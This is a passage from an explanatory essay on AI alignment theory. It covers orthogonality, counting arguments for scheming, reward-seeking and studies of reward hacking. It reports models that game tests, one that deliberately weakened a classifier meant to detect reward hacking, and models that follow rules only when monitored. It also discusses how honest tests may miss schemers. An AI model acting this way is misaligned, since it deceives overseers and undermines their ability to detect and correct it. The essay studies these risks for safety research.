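| *Orthogonality* | Wanting something for its own sake rarely makes it much harder to pursue | Difficulty of pursuit |

None of these versions concerns how likely training is to produce a given goal. The arguments for them do not support the much stronger claim that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, though the word "orthogonal" can suggest it.

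### What the thesis was meant to refute

The thesis was originally meant to refute the view, which Armstrong describes as surprisingly common, that a sufficiently intelligent AI would recognise what is right and therefore do it. An existence claim is enough for that purpose, because a single possible agent with great intelligence and bad goals is a counterexample.

Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, considers a more sophisticated form of this argument. It assumes that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right is motivated to do it. It seems to follow that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Dung replies that the last premise is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If an AI wrote excellent ethics papers and then turned everyone into paperclips,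 the premise would imply only that its papers did not express sincere moral judgements, and the AI would be just as dangerous.

The thesis does not refute the weaker view that the AI systems people actually train will usually have good goals. Dung comes closer to addressing that view by arguing that reinforcement learning can make a system excellent at maximising almost any reward function, if the reward is not too sparse. But the agent in the example with 30 switches and two doors earns a reward half the time and still learns nothing, so sparse rewards are not the only exception. Dung also suggests that the reward function determines the system's final goal, but the CoinRun agents learned a different goal from the one they were rewarded for. He leaves open whether a wide variety of reward functions could produce the general abilities that a superintelligence would need.

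### Orthogonality as an engineering question

*The orthogonality question is an engineering question* asks, for any particular goal, whether developers could realistically create a general intelligence that has it. This question is more useful for predicting real systems because the answer depends on what training can do. The essay argues that the evidence so far points to "no". Narrow training has produced narrow systems, such as protein-folding models that only fold proteins and chess engines that model only the board. The essay adds that even language models do poorly with images and have uneven abilities.

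The remark about images is out of date. General-purpose models now interpret images, operate computer programs and carry out long programming tasks. Much of their ability comes from training on the simple objective of predicting the next token. A narrow objective can therefore produce broad abilities if the data are varied enough, whereas a chess engine is narrow because nothing outside chess affects its score.

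However, general-purpose models are not clear examples of a general intelligence with a narrow goal, because training a model to predict text does not show that accurate prediction is its goal. Current models therefore weaken the essay's evidence but do not establish the opposite conclusion.

The essay's argument is stronger for agents that start from random weights and train on one simple task. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 possible positions, so an agent can learn to play it perfectly without learning much else. Here the choice of goal limits how intelligent the agent becomes. Pretraining weakens this connection, because a model can acquire broad abilities before developers train it on a narrow goal. Developers could test how much of its general ability would survive that training and whether it would pursue the narrow goal in new situations.

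### The cost of being able to pursue any goal

Beren Millidge's essay *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) is about how AI systems are built internally. In a fully modular agent, the model of the world, the planner and the reward function are separate parts, so a designer can replace the reward function without changing the rest. In many trained agents, however, the weights combine what the agent knows with what it is trained to do, and a policy learned for one reward may be useless for another. Developers accept this because planning every action from scratch takes far more computation.

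Suppose a delivery robot works in a town with 1,000 junctions. To reach one particular depot from anywhere, it needs only a list of the best turn at each junction. Separate lists for every possible destination would have a million entries. A map of the town's 2,000 streets would take much less memory, but the robot would then have to plan a route for every delivery. Millidge concludes that full generality over goals takes too much memory or computation to be practical, so different systems will trade off flexibility and efficiency differently.

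This does not contradict the orthogonality thesis, which holds that for every goal there is some agent that pursues it. Millidge is discussing a single agent that can switch to any goal. The robot with one list has a definite goal but cannot switch to another.

The essay does cast doubt on arguments that treat a goal as something developers insert into an AI after making it intelligent. How much doubt depends on how quickly the resources an AI needs grow with the range of goals it can pursue, which Millidge leaves open. The town map example shows that this growth can be slow when different goals rely on the same knowledge, and current models can follow instructions for many kinds of tasks.

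Millidge bases the trade-off partly on the no-free-lunch theorem. Under this theorem, all learning algorithms do equally well on average over all possible problems. The average gives every problem equal weight, but most possible problems have no pattern to learn, while real ones usually do. Arguments that count possible goals have a similar problem when they give every goal equal weight.

### The counting argument for scheming

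In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith examines whether an AI might scheme, which he defines as performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs.

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, roughly the period whose results affect training. If the model collects them without scheming, its goal must be something closely tied to the reward, such as the coins, something that nearly always accompanies them, or the reward itself. A schemer's goal could be almost anything beyond the episode, such as a world full of paperclips a century from now. It would collect coins to keep training from changing that goal before it could make paperclips.

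The counting argument, as Carlsmith sets it out, goes as follows:

1. Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to earn high reward.
2. Schemers can earn high reward with a very wide range of goals.
3. So among the models that earn high reward, there are in some sense more schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

The second premise applies only if the model understands how it is being trained and has goals that extend beyond the episode. Scheming must also be a good strategy for achieving those goals, which Carlsmith doubts in some cases. Training might keep changing the model's goals even if the model performs well, or the model's chance of gaining power might be too small to justify the effort.

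Carlsmith calls the direct step from 3 to 4 the strict counting argument, but doesn't rely on it. It assumes that training is equally likely to produce each model, when a selection process can favor rare options. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still go to a Mexican restaurant because he likes the food better. Hardly any arrangements of car parts make a working car, but people manage to build cars.

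To show how quickly selection can overcome large numbers, he imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent halved the number of remaining candidates, 100 steps would cancel that advantage, and large training runs have many more steps. But a step can favour non-schemers only if they differ from schemers in a way that affects training.

Carlsmith thinks schemers may well perform worse than models that don't scheme. A schemer has to work out how performing well serves its long-term goal and watch for opportunities to escape, and this extra reasoning could lower its performance. Developers might be able to widen this gap, for example by giving models less time to think.

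He puts more weight on a second version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to scheme and still earn high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight as a possibility unless there is a strong reason to think training avoids it. The number of ways matters because he would not give the same weight to a single specific motive, such as performing well so that the lab's staff get raises. But he admits the argument is unprincipled and informal.

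He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that has abilities somewhat above human level, understands its situation, and has gone through standard training on varied, long, real-world tasks. He also considers arguments about the path that training takes. For example, once a model understands its training, the easiest way for training to improve its performance might be to turn it into a schemer.

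### The parallel with overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) respond with an argument of the same form that has a false conclusion. A network overfits when it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. A network that does well on new examples has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything on them. There are therefore many more ways to overfit than to do well on new examples, so by this reasoning, training should produce networks that overfit.

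One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. With 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, about 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answer to every training problem. The share of these functions that also get more than half of the other problems right is about 10^−185,000,000. Even so, networks trained on such problems generalise.

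Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fail on new data. These networks were almost perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data, and their weights were usually close to those that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training therefore avoids bad solutions even though they exist nearby.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. In one of the standard paradoxes they mention, a factory makes cubes with edges up to one metre long. The probability that the next cube has an edge of half a metre or less is 1/2 if every edge length is equally likely, 1/4 if every face area is equally likely, and 1/8 if every volume is equally likely.

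The same happens with goals. "Make paperclips" could count as one goal or as thousands, one for each possible size of paperclip. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that the space of goals seems infinite and that the argument needs a measure, a rule that assigns a weight to each set of goals.

Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that an AI has a "goal slot" separate from the rest of its thinking. In their view, an AI learns many habits for different situations, and people may describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. If they are right, it makes little sense to assume that training fills the slot at random. Still, an AI that behaves well until it can safely seize power, and then does so, is equally dangerous whether its goal is a separate part of it or just a description of its behaviour.

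They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

### Replies to the parallel

The parallel defeats the strict argument, because it shows that a large majority of possible solutions can together have a negligible chance of resulting from training. It is less informative about scheming itself, because a schemer would do well on new examples of the same kind as part of its plan. Success on those examples is therefore evidence against overfitting but not against scheming. The corner-seeking mouse likewise did well in every new maze where the cheese was in the usual corner.

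Carlsmith replied with another story about Bob, whose town has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. It also has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Last week Bob played golf, even though the town has more cinemas than golf courses. Carlsmith thinks someone who knows nothing about Bob's taste in food should still expect him to have eaten Chinese food. To apply the lesson of overfitting to scheming, critics would have to identify something that training favours and show that non-schemers have it and schemers lack it.

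That demand is reasonable, but the story makes counting seem more reliable than it is. If Bob's choices in many other areas of life had not followed the number of options of each kind, the number of Chinese restaurants would be weak evidence about where he ate. Counting functions would lead us to expect that networks fail to generalise, yet they generalise in image recognition, speech, language and many other areas. The hazy argument is still a reason to investigate scheming, since nobody has shown that training avoids it, but it does not support any particular probability.

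Belrose and Pope argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it was no longer in a test. This is the right kind of argument because it concerns what training does. But models also learn to follow instructions in which a single "not" reverses the meaning, so a preference for gradual change cannot by itself rule out scheming.

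In the discussion that followed the essay, other defenders, including the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, argued for counting settings of the weights instead of functions. Simpler functions have more settings that compute them, so this way of counting predicts that networks will generalise.

For a simpler illustration, suppose every computer program is 100 bits long. A rule that takes 40 bits to write leaves 60 bits free, so 2^60 programs implement it. A rule that takes 60 bits has only 2^40 programs, about a million times fewer. One participant used this idea to revive the counting argument. "Pursue whatever goal the leftover bits describe" is a short rule, and if the AI can scheme, nearly any goal in those bits will lead it to perform well in training.

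This version avoids the objection about overfitting, but it relies on assumptions about how many bits each kind of AI needs and how much training penalises slow reasoning. Another participant asked what counting still adds once simplicity determines the weights. They pointed out that moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels largely corrected the agents' behaviour, even though countless strange goals would also have fitted those levels. But the CoinRun agents could not scheme, so the experiment does not test this version of the argument.

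### The measure that training induces

All these arguments depend on how likely training is to produce each goal. For a given training process, the probability of acquiring goal G is

P(G) = Σ P(training ends with weights w),

where the sum covers every setting w that gives the network goal G. There are finitely many settings on a real computer, so this is an ordinary sum. The number of possible goals does not appear in it. A goal can have a high probability because many settings produce it, or because training is especially likely to reach a few of them.

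Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals that lead to scheming and only one that does not, and all of them would earn the same reward. The probability of getting a schemer then depends entirely on the weights:

| Assumption about training | Probability of a schemer |
|---|---|
| Every goal is equally likely | 99.9% |
| Schemers as a group are as likely as non-schemers | 50% |
| Scheming needs 10 extra bits, so each such goal is 2^10 times less likely | 49% |
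| Scheming needs 20 extra bits, so each such goal is 2^20 times less likely | 0.1% |

A difference of 20 bits is enough to make a nearly certain outcome nearly impossible, but nobody has measured this difference for a system capable of scheming.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates a trained network's local volume, which is roughly the probability that randomly chosen weights would fall in the region around the network's own weights where behaviour stays nearly the same. Networks deliberately trained to generalise badly had smaller local volumes than ordinary ones. This fits the volume hypothesis, which holds that training tends to find behaviours that take up more of the space of possible weights, but the paper says more research is needed to confirm any specific version of it.

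A behaviour's volume can differ from its probability under training, since transformers learn to check a string's first bit despite Kövér and colleagues' zero-volume result. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* proposes measuring the set of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour, which would come very close to P(G). To apply this to scheming, researchers would also need a reliable way to recognise a schemer, which is difficult because a schemer would behave well whenever it realised it was being tested.

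### The same test for benign goals

A benign goal can also be possible without being likely. Arbital points out that the orthogonality thesis supports both the claim that people can build a nice AI and the claim that they can fail to. We can't infer what training will produce from the fact that a nice AI is possible, any more than we can from the fact that a paperclip maximiser is possible.

Being easy to describe also doesn't make a benign goal much more likely to result from training. A network that pursues the goal "tell the truth" has to distinguish what is true from what people believe, and training may reward something else, such as agreeing with an engineer who makes predictable mistakes.

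Belrose and Pope make a stronger argument for optimism. They argue that deep learning must be strongly biased towards networks that generalise as people want, because otherwise it would not be economically useful. Its usefulness is good evidence about situations that customers often encounter, although developers also discard many failures before customers see them. It is much weaker evidence about situations that hardly any AI system has faced, such as a chance to take power without getting caught. Belrose and Pope themselves say it is an open question which of the conflicting patterns in an AI's training data will have more influence in unfamiliar situations.

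Carlsmith asks why anyone would assume that training had produced a non-schemer. The failure of the counting argument does not settle this question, because rejecting the principle of indifference does not show that scheming is unlikely. A probability as low as 0.1% needs evidence that training avoids schemers. Belrose and Pope offer a few brief suggestions about such evidence and leave the details to a later essay.

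## Arguments about what reward training makes an AI want

Whether training favours schemers depends on what a reward does to a network. The simplest prediction is that an agent trained with rewards will come to want reward. It might then try to take control of whatever produces the reward, for example by editing the file that holds its score.

### The argument that reward is not the target

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this is unlikely. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, and each press delivers a reward. In the simplest policy gradient method, the update after action a in situation s is

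change in weights = α × R × ∇ log π(a|s),

where α is the step size, R is the return, and the last term is the direction that makes the action more probable. The return affects only the size and sign of the step. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent R or to predict it.

While the robot learns, its network is recognising rubbish and moving an arm, so the updates build up those abilities. The robot may later discover that the button causes the updates. On Turner's account, this gives it no reason to press the button, because it has never acted in order to be updated. As long as the robot never presses the button, no update directly rewards pressing it.

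Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, and later corrected this. The training formula makes a rewarded action more probable in the situation where it was taken, and the existing weights determine which computations change as a result. Because the same weights are used in many situations, an action the agent has never tried can also become likely. For example, a robot that has earned rewards for pressing lift buttons might press the reward button the first time it sees it.

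Turner uses "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. He expects trained agents to care about reward only secondarily, as he thinks people do. In a footnote, though, he guesses that most people would prefer the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza to the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure is the brain's reward, this counts against his view, because most people would then be reward optimizers about pizza. But Turner suspects that pleasure and the brain's learning signal are different things.

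Textbook theorems guarantee that certain algorithms reach the policy with the highest reward, which seems to contradict Turner. These guarantees assume very thorough exploration, and Turner replies that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues' theorem leads to the same conclusion.

Another objection is that training selects agents for high reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If agents are rewarded for reaching the only red object in a room, those that head for red objects do as well as those that seek reward. He adds that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their main aim.

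### What the argument leaves out

Turner limits his claim to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without building a separate model of the world for planning. But a policy trained by such a method may itself learn or plan. Suppose an agent has two buttons, and only the left one gives reward. A network with no memory learns to press left, and it keeps pressing left if the rewards are swapped after training. If the same algorithm instead trains a network that can remember recent rewards, and the rewarded button changes from time to time during training, the network learns to follow the reward by switching buttons after a few failures. It still does this when its weights are frozen.

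In a second reply, in the discussion below the essay, Paul Christiano argues that incomplete exploration would plausibly lead an agent to value the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice. If they differ even slightly, an agent that understands its situation can get more reward by considering what will be rewarded. If human graders overrate confident answers, such an agent will sound confident even when it is unsure.

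Turner answers that the agent may come to care about the task first and then protect that goal. A robot that cares about rubbish can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead, so it leaves the button alone. This is plausible for an agent with enough foresight, but a schemer would reason the same way to protect its goal from training. Agents that can reason this way are less likely to become reward-seekers, and developers will find it harder to correct the goals those agents already have.

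Language models raise a further difficulty, which Turner says he has not analysed. A pretrained model has been trained on text about graders, rewards and reinforcement learning, so it may reason about its grader before it receives any reward. Turner writes that if an agent already acts because it expects a reward, and the reward arrives, training strengthens that way of deciding.

### The behavioural selection model

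The behavioural selection model, a framework from December 2025, brings these considerations together. It works in four steps:

1. Treat the AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions, sometimes only in certain contexts. A motive is a pattern that favours actions the AI expects to lead to a particular result.
2. Draw a graph of causes and effects. For a coding model, actions affect how many tests the code passes and how a grader scores it. These determine the reward, the reward determines which patterns still influence the model in deployment, and that influence has effects on the world.
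3. For each motive, work out which actions it would lead to and how far they would increase the motive's own influence in deployment. This is the motive's fitness.
4. Combine fitness with an implicit prior, which covers every other reason why a motive may be more or less likely, such as pretraining, simplicity or speed.

A motive's final weight is roughly proportional to its prior multiplied by its fitness. The prior includes what the model learned from text, so a motive that is common in human writing has a higher prior.

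Suppose one attempt in 1,000 comes from reasoning about the grader and the rest come from trying to follow instructions. Grader-reasoning attempts succeed 60% of the time and instruction-following attempts 50%. If each round of training keeps the successful attempts and trains on them, it multiplies the odds of grader-reasoning by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and grader-reasoning is in the majority after 38 rounds. But if practice brings the success rate of instruction-following up to 60% after ten rounds, the advantage disappears and grader-reasoning stays at about 0.6% of attempts.

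Varied training could change this outcome. Suppose the model moves to a new kind of task every ten rounds, and each time the success rate of instruction-following resets to 50% while that of grader-reasoning stays at 60%. After four kinds of task, grader-reasoning accounts for about 60% of attempts. This result assumes that reasoning about graders carries over to new tasks better than ordinary skills do. If ordinary skills carry over just as well, varied training doesn't favor grader-reasoning in this way.

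Multiplication also means that a motive with a prior of zero stays at zero, which is the coverage problem again. A model that never tries a cheat may finish training without learning it, even if the cheat would have earned more reward. The same can happen if a grader catches a few clumsy attempts early in training, because the model may stop cheating before it discovers a subtle version that would have worked.

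### Three kinds of motive that earn the most

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes three families of motive that are about as fit as possible under this model. Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that leads almost directly to selection. The best-known kind wants a high reward on the current episode. Another kind cares only about the return on its current action, and a third wants to influence what the AI does in deployment, even if that means getting less reward.

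Schemers have a goal, such as a world full of paperclips, that being selected would help them achieve. The remaining family consists of mixtures of narrower motives, such as "pass the tests" in coding tasks and "please the reader" in conversations. No single motive has to work everywhere, as long as the mixture earns a high reward.

All three families do well in training, so which one training produces depends on the implicit prior. A mixture may fail on a new kind of task if none of its motives suit it, but it may be good enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward. Redwood Research suggests that a schemer's extra reasoning about its long-term goal could gradually disappear if training never uses it, which would leave a fitness-seeker. If that reasoning takes up time or space that the model needs for its tasks, training would tend to remove it, but otherwise it may survive.

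The families would behave differently in an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer a model a high reward for switching off a safety check and the model knows it will be withdrawn afterwards if it accepts.

| What the model wants | Likely choice |
|---|---|
| Reward on this episode | Switches the check off, since the withdrawal comes after the reward |
| Influence in deployment | Leaves the check on |
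| Paperclips in the long run | Usually leaves the check on, to keep its chance of gaining power |
| A mixture of narrow things | Depends on which motive the situation triggers |
| What its developers intend | Leaves the check on |

The test exposes the reward-seeker but not the models that want influence or paperclips. Redwood Research warns that training against such results could therefore replace a reward-seeker with a model whose goals the test can't detect. A reward-seeker might also learn to disbelieve the offer.

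### Why intended motives may lose ground

The motive that developers want often leads to slightly less reward in training than its rivals do. Suppose the tests are wrong for 2% of the tasks in a coding environment. A model that follows its developers' intentions writes correct code and fails those tests, so it succeeds on 98% of tasks. A model that wants to pass tests can succeed on 100% by writing whatever code passes.

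Developers can fix the tests or change the instructions. In a method called inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. A model that exploits them is then still following instructions, so training no longer rewards disobedience.

The intended motive may also remain more common despite a small disadvantage. If the test-passing motive starts at one attempt in 1,000 and has an advantage of 100% to 98%, it needs 342 rounds of the training described above to reach a majority. Training may stop before then, and pretraining may have made the intended motive more common by a much larger margin.

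Developers also select models by hand. They test a model before releasing it, and if it cheats they change the training and try again. This favours the intended motive over obvious cheating, but it also favours any motive that leads a model to behave well in tests. The framework is mostly useful for finding situations where two motives would earn different rewards. Where the rewards would be the same, its prediction depends on a prior that nobody has measured.

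### What reward hacking reveals

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the developers did not intend, such as editing the tests instead of fixing the code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes it from reward-seeking, in which a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards guide its behaviour. A model that always skips difficult tests may have learned only that trick.

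Sometimes the effects of reward training do spread to other situations. Højmark and colleagues cite a November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who taught a model about ways to cheat and then rewarded it in coding environments from the company's own training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave where misbehavior had earned it no reward. When asked to write a prompt for a classifier that would detect reward hacking, one such model deliberately weakened the classifier. Some versions behaved well in conversations but not in coding work, which is what a mixture of narrow motives would produce.

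Weakening the classifier is hard to explain as an attempt to earn reward on the current episode, because nobody would use the classifier there. The model may have wanted to protect its ability to cheat later, or it may have been acting like the kind of character that cheats. Inoculation prompting, which gives the model permission to cheat, partly prevents the misbehaviour from spreading. The rewarded action is the same with or without that permission, so the reward alone does not determine what the model learns. The researchers set out to produce a model that cheats, so the study does not show how often ordinary training would produce one.

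### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A model that obeys its grader and one that obeys its developers act alike whenever the grader and developers want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished these cases by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader preferred a feature of code, such as single quotation marks, and OpenAI's leadership preferred the alternative. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The documents described only what each side wanted, so the models had no examples of an AI's behaviour to imitate.

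If R is the rate at which a model's code has the feature, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader wants it, leadership doesn't) − logit R(leadership wants it, grader doesn't),

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. The measure needs both sides because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that everyone else likes it too, and adopt it to please them.

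Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They compared the grader with the leadership, users and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models' preference for the grader over each of the other three rose during the run. Preferences among those three changed much less, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

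They also tested the model on a moral choice. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise. In each column, the leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
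| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 9% figure bears directly on Turner's definition. When the late checkpoint had learned that the grader rewarded honesty and that the leadership wanted the task done, it usually gave up the task, which looks like a preference for reward over the task. But the documents also made honesty more prominent, and both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking on the early checkpoint, so part of the drop to 9% may be unrelated to the grader.

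Training on cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to cheat by editing test files. On short coding tasks, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 15 and 2 points. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least the first model had learned something broader than editing tests.

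These results come from a single o3 run and mostly from short programming tasks. On two of the four main evaluations, the rise during the run was small or uncertain. The method does not distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. The results are still evidence against extending Turner's prediction to language models, a possibility he left open. They fit his account of the mechanism well enough, since these models could already reason about graders and training could reward them for doing so.

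Højmark and colleagues also review reports on newer models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation therefore helps the model earn reward, but this doesn't show that reward is the model's goal. A student can likewise use knowledge of the marking scheme without caring about marks above all else.

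Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. The differences between evaluations support the claim of incoherence, and the trend during the o3 run supports the claim that the misalignment is becoming more like fitness-seeking.

### How a goal could reach beyond the episode

A schemer needs a goal that extends beyond the episode. If training ends on 1 July, nothing that happens on 2 July can affect the weights, so it may seem that training can't produce a model that cares about the next century.

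One argument is that goals have no time limit unless something adds one. Suppose a model earns rewards for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. "Collect coins in the next ten minutes" and "collect as many coins as possible, ever" lead to the same actions unless the model can give up coins during the ten minutes to get more afterward. If training never offers that choice, it rewards both goals equally.

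When a model must choose between a short-term and a long-term goal, training favours the short-term one. A model with five minutes to solve a mathematics problem could instead write a letter urging the world to solve it within a century. The letter gets no reward, even if it is the better way to get the problem solved eventually. A long-term goal can survive this kind of training only if pursuing it leads to the rewarded actions anyway, or if the model understands training well enough to act as though it had the short-term goal.

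Developers may also encourage long-term goals on purpose. A company that wants an AI to raise its profits over ten years cannot wait ten years to give a reward, so it might reward plans that a judge expects to work. A model that aims at long-term profit could do very well under this scheme, but so could one that aims to impress the judge, and the latter would earn more reward wherever the judge makes predictable mistakes.

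Pretraining could also lead a model to want reward beyond the current episode. People write about goals that last for decades, and they usually refer to an AI by the model's name, as if all its copies were one individual. A model that picks up this idea of itself might want reward for every copy, including copies in later episodes. This differs only slightly from wanting reward on the current episode, so a model might shift from one to the other fairly easily.

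Whether training corrects that drift depends on how episodes affect each other. Suppose a model cheats in one episode, and in a second episode it can earn a reward for honestly reporting what it did. A model that cares only about the second episode confesses. A model that also wants reward for later copies may hide the cheat so that developers don't remove the loophole, and it then loses the reward for honesty. In that case training works against the wider goal, but this pressure is absent if episodes never interact.

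Some algorithms even reward results their designers thought they had excluded. Imagine an agent that each day either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. Taking the point always earns more that day, so an agent that cares only about the current day should take it. David Krueger and colleagues (2020) found that simple policy gradient methods learned to do so. But with some settings, Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action, learned to give almost 90% of the time. An agent that usually gives has usually just received 10 points, so giving appears to earn a high reward. Developers therefore can't assume that what happens after the end they set for an episode has no effect on training.

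In the last route, training favors a long-term goal because it leads the model to scheme. If the model's present motives lead to less than the maximum reward, a long-term goal could raise its reward by giving it a reason to perform well. The model would have to understand its training, and each small change to its weights would have to raise the reward or at least not reduce it. A motive to seek reward directly would bring the same benefit with less reasoning. A schemer may also make mistakes that lower its reward, such as concluding too early that nobody is training it any more.

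There is better evidence that a long-term goal can survive training than that ordinary training would create one. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the benign long-term goal of helping as many people as possible over time, along with general knowledge of how developers oversee AI. They then rewarded it for following company rules that made it less helpful to some users. They monitored every rewarded episode, so always following the rules and following them only when monitored earned the same reward.

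During this training, the gap between the model's compliance with and without monitoring grew in all three environments. In its reasoning, the model often mentioned that breaking the rules might end its deployment and keep it from helping people later. The distant results it cared about never affected its reward, but caring about them gave it a reason to earn reward now.

The researchers had implanted the goal and worded the tasks so that this kind of reasoning was common at the start. After the same training, a comparison model without the implanted traits showed no such gap in two environments. In the third, it showed a smaller effect that came from following the rules, not from reasoning about oversight. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone did not cause the gap.

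More monitored training of the same kind would not separate the two rules. To do that, developers would have to reward compliance in episodes that the model believes are unmonitored, even though they must observe those episodes to score them. Such episodes become harder to construct as the model gets better at telling when it is being watched.
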